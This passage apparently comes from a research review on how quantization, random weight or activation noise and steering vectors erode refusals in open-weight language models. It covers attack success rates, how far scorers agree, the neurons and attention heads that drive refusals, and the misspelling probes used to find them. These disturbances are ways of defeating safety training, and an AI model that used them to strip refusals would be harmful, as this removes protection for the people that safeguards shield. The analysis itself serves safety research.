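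The measures are the same as for the wrecked Qwen2-7B: perplexity on Wikipedia text, average accuracy on 11 benchmarks, and three ASRs on about 300 harmful requests from HarmBench. The paper labels the phrase-matching score "AdvBench ASR", although its requests also come from HarmBench. The two quantization settings are W4A16, which rounds the weights to 4 bits and keeps 16-bit activations, and the stronger W4A4, which rounds both to 4 bits.

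| Disturbance | Perplexity | Accuracy | ASR, HarmBench classifier | ASR, Llama Guard 3 | ASR, refusal phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3 | 67.8% | 10.7% | 8.3% | 13.3% |
| Quantization, W4A16 | 9.0 | 65.3% | 21.0% | 18.3% | 22.8% |
| Quantization, W4A4 | 13.9 | 56.0% | 25.7% | 37.0% | 41.3% |
| Weight noise, σ = 1 | 10.4 | 64.9% | 14.7% | 11.0% | 16.3% |
| Weight noise, σ = 1.5 | 13.9 | 62.3% | 15.7% | 15.3% | 21.7% |
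| Weight noise, σ = 2 | 20.8 | 59.9% | 16.7% | 22.3% | 28.3% |
| Activation noise, α = 0.05 | 9.6 | 65.0% | 14.2% | 12.0% | 16.5% |
| Activation noise, α = 0.08 | 12.3 | 60.6% | 20.3% | 19.3% | 23.7% |
| Activation noise, α = 0.10 | 15.9 | 56.9% | 25.7% | 37.3% | 31.5% |
| Activation noise, α = 0.12 | 22.3 | 51.8% | 23.3% | 62.7% | 56.0% |

Here α is relative to the standard deviation of the activations. The unit of σ is unclear, but a higher σ still means stronger noise in the weight-noise rows.

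Every disturbance raised all three ASRs, though some of the rises are too small to be reliable on their own. With 300 requests, an ASR near 10% has a standard error of almost 2 percentage points, so the 4-point rise on HarmBench's classifier at σ = 1 could be chance.

### Matching on perplexity or on accuracy

The strongest weight noise and the strongest activation noise left the model with similar perplexities, 20.8 and 22.3. The ASR, as judged by Llama Guard, was 22% under the weight noise and 63% under the activation noise. On these figures alone, activation noise seems to harm refusals far more than weight noise that does similar general damage.

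But activation noise damaged its copy more, lowering accuracy by 16 points, compared with 8 for weight noise. Activation noise would lower accuracy by 8 points at an α slightly above 0.08. Interpolating between the neighbouring rows gives a Llama Guard ASR of about 22.5% at that level, almost exactly the weight-noise figure. Of the other two scores, the one from HarmBench's classifier is higher for activation noise (about 21%, against 17% for weight noise), while the one from phrase matching is higher for weight noise (28%, against 25% for activation noise).

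Qwen2-7B-Instruct shows the same pattern. Weight noise at σ = 2 raised its perplexity to 22.1 and lowered its accuracy to 59.6%. Activation noise at α = 0.15 raised perplexity only to 10.5, but accuracy fell slightly further, to 57.0%. The ASR, as judged by Llama Guard, was 39.0% with weight noise and 39.9% with activation noise. In both models, weight noise raises perplexity much more than activation noise does for a given loss of accuracy, so a comparison at equal perplexity matches mild weight noise with severe activation noise.

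In *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026) also found that perplexity was a poor guide to how much damage rounding activations does, although it almost always ranked rounding methods correctly within each model. When they replaced the rounding error in Llama-3.2-3B with Gaussian noise of the same size, perplexity stayed the same, but accuracy on trivia questions fell 3.1 times as much as it had with rounding.

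W4A4 quantization and activation noise also produce similar ASRs when matched on accuracy. Llama-3-8B's accuracy was 56.0% under W4A4 and 56.9% under activation noise at α = 0.10. The ASRs were identical on HarmBench's classifier and nearly identical on Llama Guard, but differed by 10 points on phrase matching. The milder W4A16 doesn't fit this pattern. It did slightly less general damage than weight noise at σ = 1 or activation noise at α = 0.05, but its ASRs were about 6 or 7 points higher than theirs on every score.

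### Whether refusals are more fragile than ability

Liu and colleagues conclude that safety training is fragile under simple disturbances. W4A16 looks like the clearest case, because the attack success rate roughly doubled from 10% while accuracy fell by only 2.5 points from 68%. However, these changes are on different scales, and it is fairer to compare the share of its ability that the model lost with the share of its safe replies that it lost.

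The copy of Qwen2-7B ruined by W4A4 quantization scored 31% on the same benchmarks, which can serve as a rough floor for accuracy. Before quantization, Llama-3-8B scored about 36 points above that floor, and W4A16 removed 2.5 of those points, or 7%. The share of its replies that HarmBench's classifier labelled safe fell from 89.3% to 79.0%, a relative drop of 12%.

| Disturbance | Ability lost | Safe replies lost, HarmBench classifier | Safe replies lost, Llama Guard 3 | Safe replies lost, refusal phrases |
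|---|---|---|---|---|
| W4A16 | 7% | 12% | 11% | 11% |
| Weight noise, σ = 2 | 22% | 7% | 15% | 17% |
| Activation noise, α = 0.10 | 30% | 17% | 32% | 21% |
| W4A4 | 32% | 17% | 31% | 32% |
| Activation noise, α = 0.12 | 44% | 14% | 59% | 49% |

Refusals degraded more than ability on all three scores under W4A16, but ability degraded more on all three under the strongest weight noise. In the other rows, either the scorers disagree about which degraded more or the difference is too small to tell. These data therefore support the claim that disturbances weaken refusals, but not the stronger claim that refusals generally fail before ability does.

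ASR can also rise when refusals are no more fragile than answers. Suppose a disturbance reverses 10% of a model's decisions, refusals and answers alike. The undisturbed Llama-3-8B refused about 268 of the 300 requests and answered 32. It would lose about 27 refusals and gain 3, raising its ASR from 10.7% to about 18.5%, because it started with more refusals than answers. Qwen2-7B already answered about 89 of the requests, so the same disturbance would raise its ASR by only 4 points. Its measured ASRs did move less than Llama's. At σ = 1, for example, none of the three changed by more than 2 points.

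### When the safety scores disagree

The three scores stay fairly close under mild noise and diverge as it gets stronger. When α rose from 0.10 to 0.12 on Llama-3-8B, the model refused far fewer requests but did not carry out more of them. The phrase-matching score rose from 31.5% to 56.0% and Llama Guard's from 37.3% to 62.7%, while the HarmBench classifier's fell slightly, from 25.7% to 23.3%.

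At α = 0.12, about 168 of the 300 replies contained no stock refusal, but HarmBench's classifier labelled only 70 as carrying out the request. Even if all 70 are among the 168, at least 98 replies neither contained a stock refusal nor carried out the request. Llama Guard flagged about 188 replies as unsafe, so at least 20 of those must have contained a stock refusal.

Llama Guard classifies whether the content is unsafe, while HarmBench's classifier checks for the specific behaviour requested. A reply can also contain no refusal and still not help anyone, as in the 73 answers that Olszowiec and colleagues examined.

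Harmful help must be correct to be useful, and none of the three scorers tests correctness. At α = 0.12, the noise that removed the refusals also removed about 44% of the ability that the benchmarks measure, so some of the replies that HarmBench's classifier counted as harmful probably contain errors that would stop them from working. A rising ASR is still a warning to developers that a safeguard has weakened, but it does not measure how much dangerous help a model can give.

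The stricter score can miss replies that a human would label harmful. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, labelled 800 replies by hand and compared the labels with those of a language-model judge that also looked for harmful content. For one small Qwen model, the judge labelled 21% of replies harmful and Kaya labelled 38%. Much of the gap involved replies that reached the 128-token limit. The judge tended to count a reply only if the harmful content appeared, whereas Kaya also counted replies that had clearly begun to deliver it.

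### Rounding error as noise

Quantization can be treated as noise because rounding adds a small error to every value. Suppose the permitted values are a distance Δ apart. Rounding to the nearest one produces an error e between −Δ/2 and Δ/2. If the original values are spread evenly within each step, every error in that range is equally likely, so the mean error is zero and the variance is

(1/Δ) × ∫ e² de, taken from −Δ/2 to Δ/2, which equals Δ²/12.

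The standard deviation is Δ/√12, or about 0.29Δ.

The approximation holds if the distribution of weights changes little across one rounding step, even though real weights are not spread evenly. *WaterSIC* (2026) reports that the weights in Llama-3-8B's MLP blocks closely follow a smooth Gaussian curve, which supports the approximation for those weights.

The formula predicts the size of the error well. Many 4-bit formats divide the weights into groups of 64 and give each group its own 16 levels, spaced from the lowest weight to the highest. Sixty-four Gaussian numbers typically span about 4.7 standard deviations, and 16 levels make 15 steps, so Δ is about 0.31 standard deviations and the error is about 0.09 standard deviations. In two 3-billion-parameter models, Kaya measured errors of 9.3% and 9.4% of the weight norm in a typical matrix. With 8 bits there are 255 steps, so the error is 17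 times smaller and its variance is 289 times smaller.

Individual rounding errors have a flat distribution with hard limits, unlike the bell curve of Gaussian noise. This difference matters little, because a model adds up thousands of rounding errors and such sums are close to Gaussian. Gong, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes Quantization for Large Language Models Hard?*, tested this by adding Gaussian noise, uniform noise and noise of constant size with random signs to the weights and activations of four models. At equal strength, all three did similar damage. The damage depended much more on how the size of the noise varied with the size of the values it was added to. Noise that grew with the size of each value did the least harm, while noise that was largest on the smallest values almost completely destroyed performance.

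The Gaussian approximation also gives a simple account of how refusals flip. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) treats refusal as a linear decision, in which the model refuses when a weighted sum of its activations exceeds a threshold by some margin m > 0. Rounding adds many small errors to the sum. If their total has standard deviation s, the chance that a refusal flips is

Φ(−m/s),

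where Φ is the cumulative probability of a standard Gaussian. A refusal whose margin equals s flips 16% of the time. At 2s the chance is 2.3%, and at 3s it is 0.13%, so rounding should break the weakest refusals and leave the firm ones alone.

*The Vulnerability Window* (2026) tested the same formula on reward models, which compare two answers and prefer one. Across 30 combinations of model and quantizer, 89% to 100% of the flipped preferences had margins below 2s. The formula failed for a language model acting as a judge, Qwen2.5-3B with 4-bit weights. It predicted that 23.6% of the judgements would flip, but 37.6% did. Many of these had margins of 3s to 5s, which Gaussian noise would hardly ever reverse.

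One reason to be cautious about modelling rounding error as Gaussian noise is that the value being rounded completely determines the error. This matters most for activations, where a few outliers can be enormous. The simplest 4-bit scheme rounds all the activations in a token's vector using a step one seventh the size of the largest. Sathyanarayanan and Xu found that the largest value was 7 to 47 times the root-mean-square value in the layer inputs they examined. At a ratio of 7, the step is as large as a typical activation, and everything below half that size becomes zero. At 47, the step is nearly seven times the typical size, and almost all values except the outliers round to zero.

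Erasing a value h adds an error of exactly −h, which leaves nothing for later layers to recover. Random noise leaves the signal in place, so a later layer can still recover some of it by averaging. When Sathyanarayanan and Xu disturbed a single layer, random noise of the same size preserved much more of the models' ability to use information from the prompt than rounding did. Many quantizers therefore rotate the vector before rounding, which spreads the outliers over all its entries. Outliers plausibly explain why W4A4 raised Llama-3-8B's perplexity to only 13.9 but Qwen2-7B's to 3,232.

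### The unit of the weight noise

Values of 1 to 2 are far too large to be in the units of the weights, but the perplexities help show what σ means. For small noise, the average loss should rise in proportion to σ², as in the formula for training under noise. The loss is the logarithm of perplexity, and in Llama-3-8B it rose by 0.230, 0.517 and 0.918 at σ = 1, 1.5 and 2. These rises are in the ratio 1 : 2.24 : 3.99, and Qwen2-7B's are in the ratio 1 : 2.24 : 3.96, both very close to the predicted 1 : 2.25 : 4. The reported σ is therefore probably the true noise scale multiplied by a constant.

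W4A16 quantization, which raised Llama-3-8B's loss by 0.087, allows a rough estimate of that constant. If the rounding error was about 9% of the weight norm, as in Kaya's models, then the noise at σ = 1 was about √(0.230/0.087) ≈ 1.6 times as large, or 15% of the norm. For weights with a typical size of 0.02, that is a standard deviation of 0.003, so the unit is probably on the order of 0.001. That would put the experiments within the range Tice and colleagues swept on the same Llama model and near the 0.001 that Gan and Isola used. The estimate assumes that rounding error and Gaussian noise of equal size do equal damage, which is only approximately true.

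The constant also seems to change between experiments. After further safety training, Qwen2-7B had a perplexity of 22.5 at σ = 2 in one set of results, but 12.4 in another set that followed a few more training steps. Without noise, its perplexity was 7.6 in both. The second set also doesn't follow the σ² rule, so it is safest to compare σ values within a single set of results.

### Rounding error against random error of the same size

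Comparing W4A16 with weight noise can't show whether the pattern of the rounding error matters, because the two disturbances also differ in size. To remove that difference, Kaya computed the 4-bit rounding error E for each weight matrix and built models with other errors of the same size, by shuffling E within its groups, replacing it with Gaussian noise or reversing its sign. Kaya also built one model with half the error and one with twice the error.

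At 4 bits, one model complied with harmful requests more often and another less often. When Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply to a harmful request, 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B continued into harmful content 24.2% of the time, compared with 18.0% for the original. Without such a start, 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of 400 jailbreak prompts, compared with 45.0% for the original. A third model, Qwen3-4B, did not change significantly in either test. The table gives both changes in percentage points.

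| Error added to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B, reply started for it | Llama-3.2-3B, jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Real rounding error, E | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Half of E | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Twice E | +10.7 | −17.8 |
| E with its sign reversed | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Six shuffled or Gaussian errors, average | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| Six shuffled or Gaussian errors, range | −2.5 to +2.7 | −7.3 to +6.5 |

The effects of the random errors averaged close to zero, while the effect of the real error grew with its size and appeared to change direction with its sign. Neither reversed-sign result is statistically significant alone, but both differ clearly from the result for the real error. The pattern of rounding therefore determined which way refusals moved. The half-size error in Llama-3.2-3B barely changed how well the model predicted text, so a perplexity test would probably have missed the shift of almost 6 points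 in refusals.

Llama-3.2-3B complied less but did not get better at recognising harm, since its refusal rate on harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak also rose by 5.7 points. Other 4-bit methods gave different results. AWQ, which uses sample text to choose how to round, reproduced the shift in Qwen2.5-3B but not the one in Llama-3.2-3B, and the Q4_K_M format of the llama.cpp software produced neither shift.

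The effect of random noise varies between draws, which matters when interpreting any experiment that uses only a few. On Llama-3.2-3B, one Gaussian draw raised compliance by 6.5 points and another of the same size raised it by only 0.3. Several of the differences between disturbances in Llama-3-8B are no larger than the gap between those two draws. The 10-point rise under W4A16 is larger, but it comes from one quantized copy of one model, and the same format slightly lowered two of the three attack success rates on Qwen2-7B.

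## Random disturbance of activations and the loss of refusals

In *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails*, Shahani, Miandoab and Scheutz (2025) added Gaussian noise to the activations of several open-weight models, which raised the rate of harmful output by up to 27%. Deeper safety fine-tuning gave no extra protection. Chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, stayed largely intact.

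It is unclear from the abstract whether the 27% rise is in percentage points or relative to the starting rate. A model that produced harmful output 10% of the time would end at 37% if the rise is in points, but at 12.7% if it is relative. "Up to" also means that 27% was the largest of several rises, so most were smaller. A rise of 27 points would fall well within the range that Liu and colleagues found with activation noise, which was about 3 to 54 points on one model, depending on the strength of the noise and the scorer.

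Noise turns a refusal into compliance when it is larger than the margin by which the model would have refused. Safety training that teaches a model to refuse more kinds of request doesn't necessarily widen the margin on requests it already refused, which could explain the result for deeper fine-tuning. A test without noise can't show whether the margin widened.

### The same random vector at every token

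Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *The Rogue Scalpel*, also disturbed activations at random, but in a different way. They were studying activation steering, a technique for controlling a model by adding a chosen vector to its residual stream. At one layer, they replaced the stream x at every token with

x + αv, where α = c × μ.

Here v is a vector of length 1, μ is the average length of the stream at that layer, and c sets the strength. With c = 1, the added vector is as long as the stream is on average. To get a random v, they drew Gaussian numbers and rescaled them to length 1. They call this random noise, but within a run they added the same vector at every token of the prompt and the reply, apart from special formatting tokens.

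The models came from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Falcon families and had 3 to 70 billion parameters. The requests were the 100 harmful prompts of JailbreakBench, ten in each of ten categories. Without steering, compliance was 0%. The current abstract of *The Rogue Scalpel* reports that random vectors raised compliance to between 1% and 13%, whereas the first version, from September 2025, gave 2% to 27%. That 27% is unrelated to the 27% of Shahani, Miandoab and Scheutz.

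Both upper figures describe the worst category of request, not a typical one. In the first version, 27% was the rate for malware and hacking requests to Llama 3 8B. The averages over all 100 requests are much lower, and they also fell between versions:

| | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama model | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Depth of the steered layer | one third | one half |
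| Strength c, Llama | 2.0 | 0.75 |
| Strength c, Qwen2.5-7B | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Average compliance, Llama | 17% | 4.6% |
| Average compliance, Qwen2.5-7B | 10% | 3.8% |

The weaker push is the most likely reason for the fall, but the layer and the Llama model changed too, and the table doesn't separate their effects. A transformer rescales the stream to a standard length before each block. A random vector is nearly perpendicular to the stream, so adding one of relative length c makes the total √(1 + c²) times as long, and rescaling then shrinks the original content by the same factor. At c = 2, the next block receives the original content at 45% of its usual size, with a constant vector making up the rest. At c = 0.75, it receives 80%. The first version therefore tested models under severe disturbance, and the revised figures are a better guide to the effects of moderate steering.

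### How the replies were judged

A second language model, Qwen3-8B, labelled each reply safe or unsafe. It was instructed to label incoherent or repetitive text safe, even if the text contained harmful facts, and to ignore disclaimers. This avoids the main fault of refusal-phrase matching.

To check the judge, Korznikov and colleagues had people label 100 replies it had labelled unsafe, one for each request, all from Llama 3.1 8B under random steering. The people disagreed with the judge on six, so 94% of the sampled unsafe labels were right. For at least 94 of the 100 requests, then, at least one random vector produced a reply that people judged unsafe. The check didn't cover replies labelled safe, so some harmful replies may be missing from the count.

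The scoring ignored disclaimers, which mattered because some replies included one and still gave the harmful content. In a demonstration with a vector for the concept "brand identity", Llama 3.1 8B began one reply by saying it would not write the scam email the user wanted, then wrote it as a sample. Other replies presented the harmful content as fiction or as a thought experiment. Matching on refusal phrases could well have scored some of these replies as refusals.

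### Strength, layer and model

The first version has the most detailed sweep, which tried 1,000 random vectors on a single request about bomb-making. Compliance rose with the strength of the vector and then fell. Falcon3-7B peaked at 4% when the added vector was as long as the residual stream activation, while Llama 3 8B needed a vector twice as long as the activation to reach 8%. Stronger vectors made the replies incoherent, and the judge counted incoherent replies as safe. The peak is therefore where further damage to the model's language starts to outweigh further damage to its refusals. With phrase matching, measured compliance would probably have kept rising towards 100%.

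In Llama 3 8B, steering worked best in the middle layers and much less well in the late ones. A likely reason is that by the time the late layers are reached, the response is mostly determined and few layers remain to disrupt. The difference doesn't come from a relatively weaker disturbance, since α scales with the length of the stream at each layer. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the model forms abstract concepts and its policy on refusing in the middle layers, but those layers may just be more sensitive to any disturbance, and a sweep over layers can't distinguish the two explanations.

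Larger models were not obviously better protected. In the first version, random vectors made Llama-3-70B comply with about a quarter of requests, compared with 17% for the 8B model and 5.7% for Falcon3-7B. Larger models have wider basins in weight space and so tolerate more weight noise, but that tolerance may not extend to changes in the activations. The comparison is loose because the strength that causes the most compliance differs between models, so a single setting can be near the peak for one model and far from it for another.

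Korznikov and colleagues also found that random vectors can be combined into one that weakens refusals on many requests that weren't used to make it, though how well this worked varied greatly between models.

### Random vectors and meaningful ones

In practice, people steer models with vectors that represent something meaningful. These often come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that learns to express a layer's activations as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. Many of these vectors, called features, match a recognisable concept. Korznikov and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B with 1,000 features from an SAE made by Goodfire, an interpretability company.

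The first version reported that features raised compliance by 2 to 4 points more than random vectors did, while the revised abstract reports only that their harmful potential is "comparable". In the first version, 668 of the 1,000 features made the model comply with at least five of the 100 requests, and the most harmful feature made it comply with 49. In the revision, these figures are 353 and 35. Of 1,000 random vectors tested on the same model, 387 made it comply with at least five requests, so a feature's meaning seems to add little to the danger that comes from its length.

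These counts contain much the same information as the averages, though they sound more alarming. If every random vector independently had a 4.6% chance of making the model comply with each request, 49% of vectors would succeed on at least five out of 100 requests. The measured share in Llama was 39%. For Qwen2.5-7B, an average of 3.8% would give 33%, and the measured share was 31%. Most of these vectors are better described as slightly harmful on average than as specially able to break the model. Llama's share was lower than the calculated 49%, which suggests that its compliance was somewhat concentrated in fewer, more harmful vectors.

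A vector that made the model comply with one harmful request was only slightly more likely than average to do so with another, even in the same category. A developer who wanted to offer steering to users therefore could not show that a vector was safe by testing it on a few harmful requests. But the finding also implies that any one ordinary vector does limited damage.

Korznikov and colleagues found only a slight tendency for vectors that defeat firmly refused requests to defeat weakly refused ones too. This counts against a simple explanation in which a model refuses whenever a single weighted sum of its activations exceeds a threshold. A fixed vector would shift that sum by roughly the same amount on every request, so any vector strong enough to defeat a firmly refused request would also defeat all the weakly refused ones. The most harmful features were also almost perpendicular to the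 refusal direction, which separates harmful from harmless requests in the model's activations. By contrast, *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) found a partial overlap between that direction and the steering vectors it examined, and attributes their effect on safety to this overlap. The two findings are compatible if different vectors weaken refusals in different ways.

A test with only a few random vectors can easily miss their effect on refusals. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) added vectors in three fixed random directions to a model's residual stream and tested its refusals, apparently of questions it would get wrong rather than of harmful requests. Vectors with a smaller norm than the stream changed nothing. With a larger norm, one of the three directions partly broke the refusals. An effect of 4% on 30 questions would change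 about one answer per direction, which would be easy to overlook.

### Fresh noise against a fixed vector

Fresh noise adds a different random error to each token's activations, while a fixed vector adds the same error to all of them. The two kinds of error can have the same length and are indistinguishable on a single token, but they differ when a model combines information from many tokens.

An attention block does this by taking a weighted average. Suppose it gives token i a weight aᵢ, with all the weights adding up to 1, and that each token carries independent noise with standard deviation σ. The noise in the average then has standard deviation

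σ × √(a₁² + a₂² + … ).

With 100 equally weighted tokens, this is σ/10. A fixed vector αv contributes

a₁αv + a₂αv + … = αv,

which is the full push, however many tokens there are. Fresh noise cancels itself in part, and a fixed vector never does.

More of the fresh noise cancels when the model spreads its attention more widely. If one token gets half the weight and 99 others share the rest, the noise in the average only halves. This cancellation applies only to what attention brings in from other positions. Each token's own residual stream keeps its added noise at full size, and the MLP blocks take that stream as input.

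Fresh noise does more harm than a fixed vector in one respect, because it can make the model attend to the wrong words. An attention block computes its weights by comparing a query from the current token with a key from each earlier one. A fixed vector shifts all the keys alike, which raises or lowers every comparison by about the same amount. The weights depend only on differences between comparisons, so this change cancels out, though not exactly, because of position encoding and the rescaling of the stream. The shift in the query still has an effect. Fresh noise shifts each key differently, so the changes don't cancel in this way. The model may then misread one word of a request and answer a harmless version of it, an error that Olszowiec and colleagues often saw under activation noise.

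A fixed vector is closer to weight noise than to fresh activation noise. Adding the same vector at every token has the same effect as giving the previous layer a new constant term, which produces a slightly different model that behaves consistently. Korznikov and colleagues ran their models with no randomness in choosing tokens, so under a given vector, a model either always refuses a particular request or always complies with it.

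A compliance rate can mean different things under a fixed vector and under fresh noise. With a fixed vector, a 5% rate means that the model complies for one in twenty pairs of vector and request, and repeating a request with the same vector gives the same result. With fresh noise, the same rate could mean that one in twenty requests succeeds every time, or that every request has a one-in-twenty chance of succeeding on each attempt. In the second case, a user who asked 20 times would have a 64% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. A single run per request can't distinguish the two cases, so studies of fresh noise would be more informative if they repeated each request.

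The timing of a disturbance also matters. *Steering Externalities* (2026), which studied steering vectors made for harmless purposes, traces part of their harm to the first words of a reply. Steering makes the words that usually open a refusal less likely and words that open a helpful answer more likely. It also moves the model's internal state for a harmful request towards the states that harmless requests produce. A fixed vector keeps acting after the opening, which may be why some steered replies began with a disclaimer and then complied. Noise that is redrawn at each token has to happen to favour the wrong words during the opening to prevent a refusal in this way, but a wrong opening word stays in the text and influences every later token.

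None of these papers tests both fresh noise and a fixed vector of equal length in the same layer of one model. A difference between the figures of Shahani, Miandoab and Scheutz and those of Korznikov and colleagues could therefore be due to either the kind of disturbance or its size.

### Whether reasoning survives when safety fails

Shahani, Miandoab and Scheutz's finding about reasoning is the more surprising part of their result, because a chain of thought runs to hundreds of tokens and one wrong digit can spoil it, while a refusal usually depends on its first few tokens.

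Writing out the reasoning steps gives some protection, because noise too weak to change which token the model writes does not change the text. *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) compared written reasoning with latent reasoning, in which a model passes its activations from one step to the next without turning them into words. As the noise grew, the accuracy of written reasoning stayed flat up to a threshold and then dropped, while that of latent reasoning fell from the start. If six latent steps each add an independent error and pass on the earlier ones unchanged, the final error is √6, or about 2.4, times as large as that of one step.

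The comparison somewhat favours written reasoning because the noise entered the written version just before the output, where it can change the choice of token but not the activations stored for later tokens. Noise in the middle layers affects both. *Learning When to Think Aloud in Latent Reasoning* (2026) nevertheless supports the same conclusion. It introduces VITAL, a method in which a model reasons partly in activations and partly in written tokens. When noise was added to the hidden states of Llama-3.2-1B, VITAL lost less accuracy on the GSM8K word problems than Coconut, which reasons entirely in activations.

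However, refusals are also written in tokens, so the same filter protects them, and it can't by itself explain why reasoning would survive noise that removes refusals. If anything, reasoning should be more fragile. Suppose a solution contains ten close decisions, each with a margin of twice the noise. Each flips with probability 2.3%, so all ten survive 79% of the time. A refusal that depends on one decision with the same margin survives 98% of the time.

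Reasoning can hold up better than refusals under noise only if refusals have smaller margins or the model recovers from many of its altered decisions. The second is plausible, because a solution can reach the same number by a different route, and models with slightly disturbed weights often reword their answers and still get them right. A model that has begun to comply with a harmful request could also switch to refusing, but safety training may have given it less practice at that.

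The result must also depend on how strong the noise is. Safety and reasoning both survive weak enough noise and both fail under strong enough noise, so a gap between them can appear only at intermediate strengths. The width of that gap depends on the reasoning test. In the latent-reasoning experiment, the same noise that quickly reduced accuracy on the arithmetic problems in GSM8K left it fairly stable on ProsQA, a set of logic questions that require a search through linked statements. Testing only on ProsQA could therefore have led a researcher to conclude that latent reasoning was robust. Whether safety appears to fail first can depend on whether reasoning is measured with arithmetic or logic.

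When Liu and colleagues added noise to Llama-3-8B's activations, the model's ability fell along with its refusals. This result doesn't directly contradict Shahani, Miandoab and Scheutz, because Liu and colleagues' benchmarks mostly test something other than long written reasoning.

Experiments by Olszowiec and colleagues on looped models support the same point, with noise added only once. In five of their eight models, the prompt enters the loop at the start and afterwards exists only in the state that the loop passes along. Four of these five belong to the Ouro family, and their answers stayed intact until the noise vector was as long as the state vector. Answers from the fifth, LoopUS, stayed intact until the noise was half as long. Understanding and refusal failed over the same range of noise. At twice the length of the state, the models began to misread requests and their refusals became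 unreliable, and at four times, they produced broken or unrelated text.

The other three models read the prompt again on every pass, and developers trained them to start from a random state. Noise fifty times as large as the state barely affected them. Across all eight models, noise turned at most 4% of the answers to safety-related requests into successful jailbreaks, close to the 4.6% and 3.8% that fixed random vectors produced in ordinary Llama and Qwen models. The agreement is partly luck, given how much the models and disturbances differ. But both sets of results come from experiments that distinguished harmful help from mere failure to refuse, and both are far below the rates found by phrase matching in badly disturbed models.

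## Which layers, neurons and directions matter

To find out where a model's refusals come from, researchers disturb one part of the network, keep the rest fixed and measure what changes. They need to measure safety and general ability separately to tell whether only refusals depend on that part or everything does.

### One layer at a time

Liu and colleagues gave each layer a sensitivity score. They added noise to layer ℓ alone, then quantized layer ℓ alone, and recorded how much each change raised the model's loss f on safety training data:

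S(ℓ) = S_noise(ℓ) + λ × S_quant(ℓ).

Each term is f(model with only layer ℓ disturbed) − f(original model), and λ sets how much quantization counts.

For small noise, the first term measures curvature, as in the formula for training under noise, but only for that layer's weights. Noise in different layers is independent, so the layers' noise terms add up to the rise that noise in the whole model would cause, and each term is that layer's share of the model's total fragility. This no longer holds once the noise is strong enough for errors in one layer to worsen errors in the next.

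Pruning deletes the weights a network needs least, so pruning research already has scores for the importance of weights. SNIP multiplies a weight's size by the gradient of the loss, which estimates how much the loss would change if the weight were deleted. WANDA multiplies the weight's size by the size of its inputs. Liu and colleagues found that both scores produce a different pattern across layers from the sensitivity score. Some difference is expected, because deleting a weight moves it a known distance in a known direction, while noise can move it either way. The gradient's effect therefore cancels on average, leaving only the effect of curvature.

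They then used each kind of score to choose which layers to train further for robustness. Choosing layers by sensitivity score gave the lowest attack success rate, or close to it, under every disturbance. The pruning scores did well under weight noise but noticeably worse under other disturbances. This is a little odd, since the sensitivity score simulates weight noise and should have its clearest advantage there.

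The score doesn't include a measure of ability. If noise in one layer raises both the safety loss and the loss on ordinary text by 0.3, while noise in another raises the safety loss by 0.2 and the loss on ordinary text by 0.02, the first layer gets the higher score, but the second is more specific to safety. The score is a reasonable guide to which layers need reinforcing, but it can't show where refusal is located.

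### From detecting harm to refusing

Researchers have since studied the individual components within layers. An attention block has many heads, each of which draws different information from earlier tokens. An MLP has thousands of neurons, each of which adds its own fixed vector to the residual stream in proportion to its activation. In *From Detection to Refusal*, Chu, Sun and Weng (2026) searched for the heads and neurons responsible for refusals in six models with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

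Chu and colleagues wrote 51 pairs of prompts that differ in a word that determines whether the request is harmful, such as asking how to make a "bomb" or a "model" from everyday items. Some attention heads, mostly in the early and middle layers, attended more to the changed word when it was harmful, and the paper calls these harmful detection heads. Other heads and some MLP neurons, called refusal heads and safety neurons, wrote into the residual stream along the direction that separates refusals from helpful answers. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) likewise cites evidence that models recognise harm and carry out refusals in different layers.

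Chu and colleagues removed up to 5% of attention heads, starting with the strongest detection heads, and measured how much the untouched refusal heads still contributed to refusal. The contribution fell steeply, whereas removing the same number of heads at random, averaged over ten draws, hardly changed it. When they removed up to 3% of the neurons, the contribution fell even more steeply for safety neurons and again hardly changed for random ones.

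Removing heads can't prove that detection heads send a signal to refusal heads, because both might depend on something earlier. To test for a direct link, Chu and colleagues swapped only the detection heads' output between the two prompts of a pair. In five models, giving the harmful prompt the output from its neutral twin closed 20% to 35% of the gap in the refusal heads' contribution. Giving the neutral prompt the output from its harmful twin closed 39% to 71%. The asymmetry suggests that detection heads can trigger the refusal heads, but that other routes also carry the signal, so blocking the detection heads leaves part of it in place. In Llama 3 8B the figures were only 0.7% and 18%, so most of the signal in that model must travel by other routes.

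Strengthening the same parts made the models safer. Under an attack that appends optimised nonsense text to a harmful request, the average share of safe replies rose from about 43% to about 70%. Accuracy on four benchmarks fell by about 2 points on average, though Qwen2.5-7B's fell by nearly 8 on one of them. Five of the six models also became more likely to refuse harmless requests that sounded dangerous. Mistral refused 48% of these requests, up from 32%, which is a substantial drawback for ordinary users.

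### Fifty neurons and the wording of refusals

*Perturbation Probing* (Liu, Li and Wu, 2026) describes a method for finding influential neurons with very little computation. The method disturbs the prompt rather than the network. The paper comes from researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks, whose threat-research group, Unit 42, publicised the method in August 2026.

The method relies on the first token of a reply, because refusals and helpful answers usually open with different words. Before choosing a token, the model gives every candidate a score, called a logit. The logit gap is

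F = (average logit of typical refusal openings) − (average logit of typical compliant openings).

A positive gap F predicts a refusal. In three model families, the sign of F correctly predicted whether the model refused on 94% to 100% of harmful prompts.

Liu, Li and Wu ran each harmful prompt twice, once as written and once with its key words slightly misspelt, which disrupts the model's recognition of them. They then scored every MLP neuron:

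importance = (how strongly the neuron's output pushes F) × (how much its activation changes between the two runs).

The misspelling can change refusal through a neuron only if that neuron reacts to the misspelling and can affect refusal.

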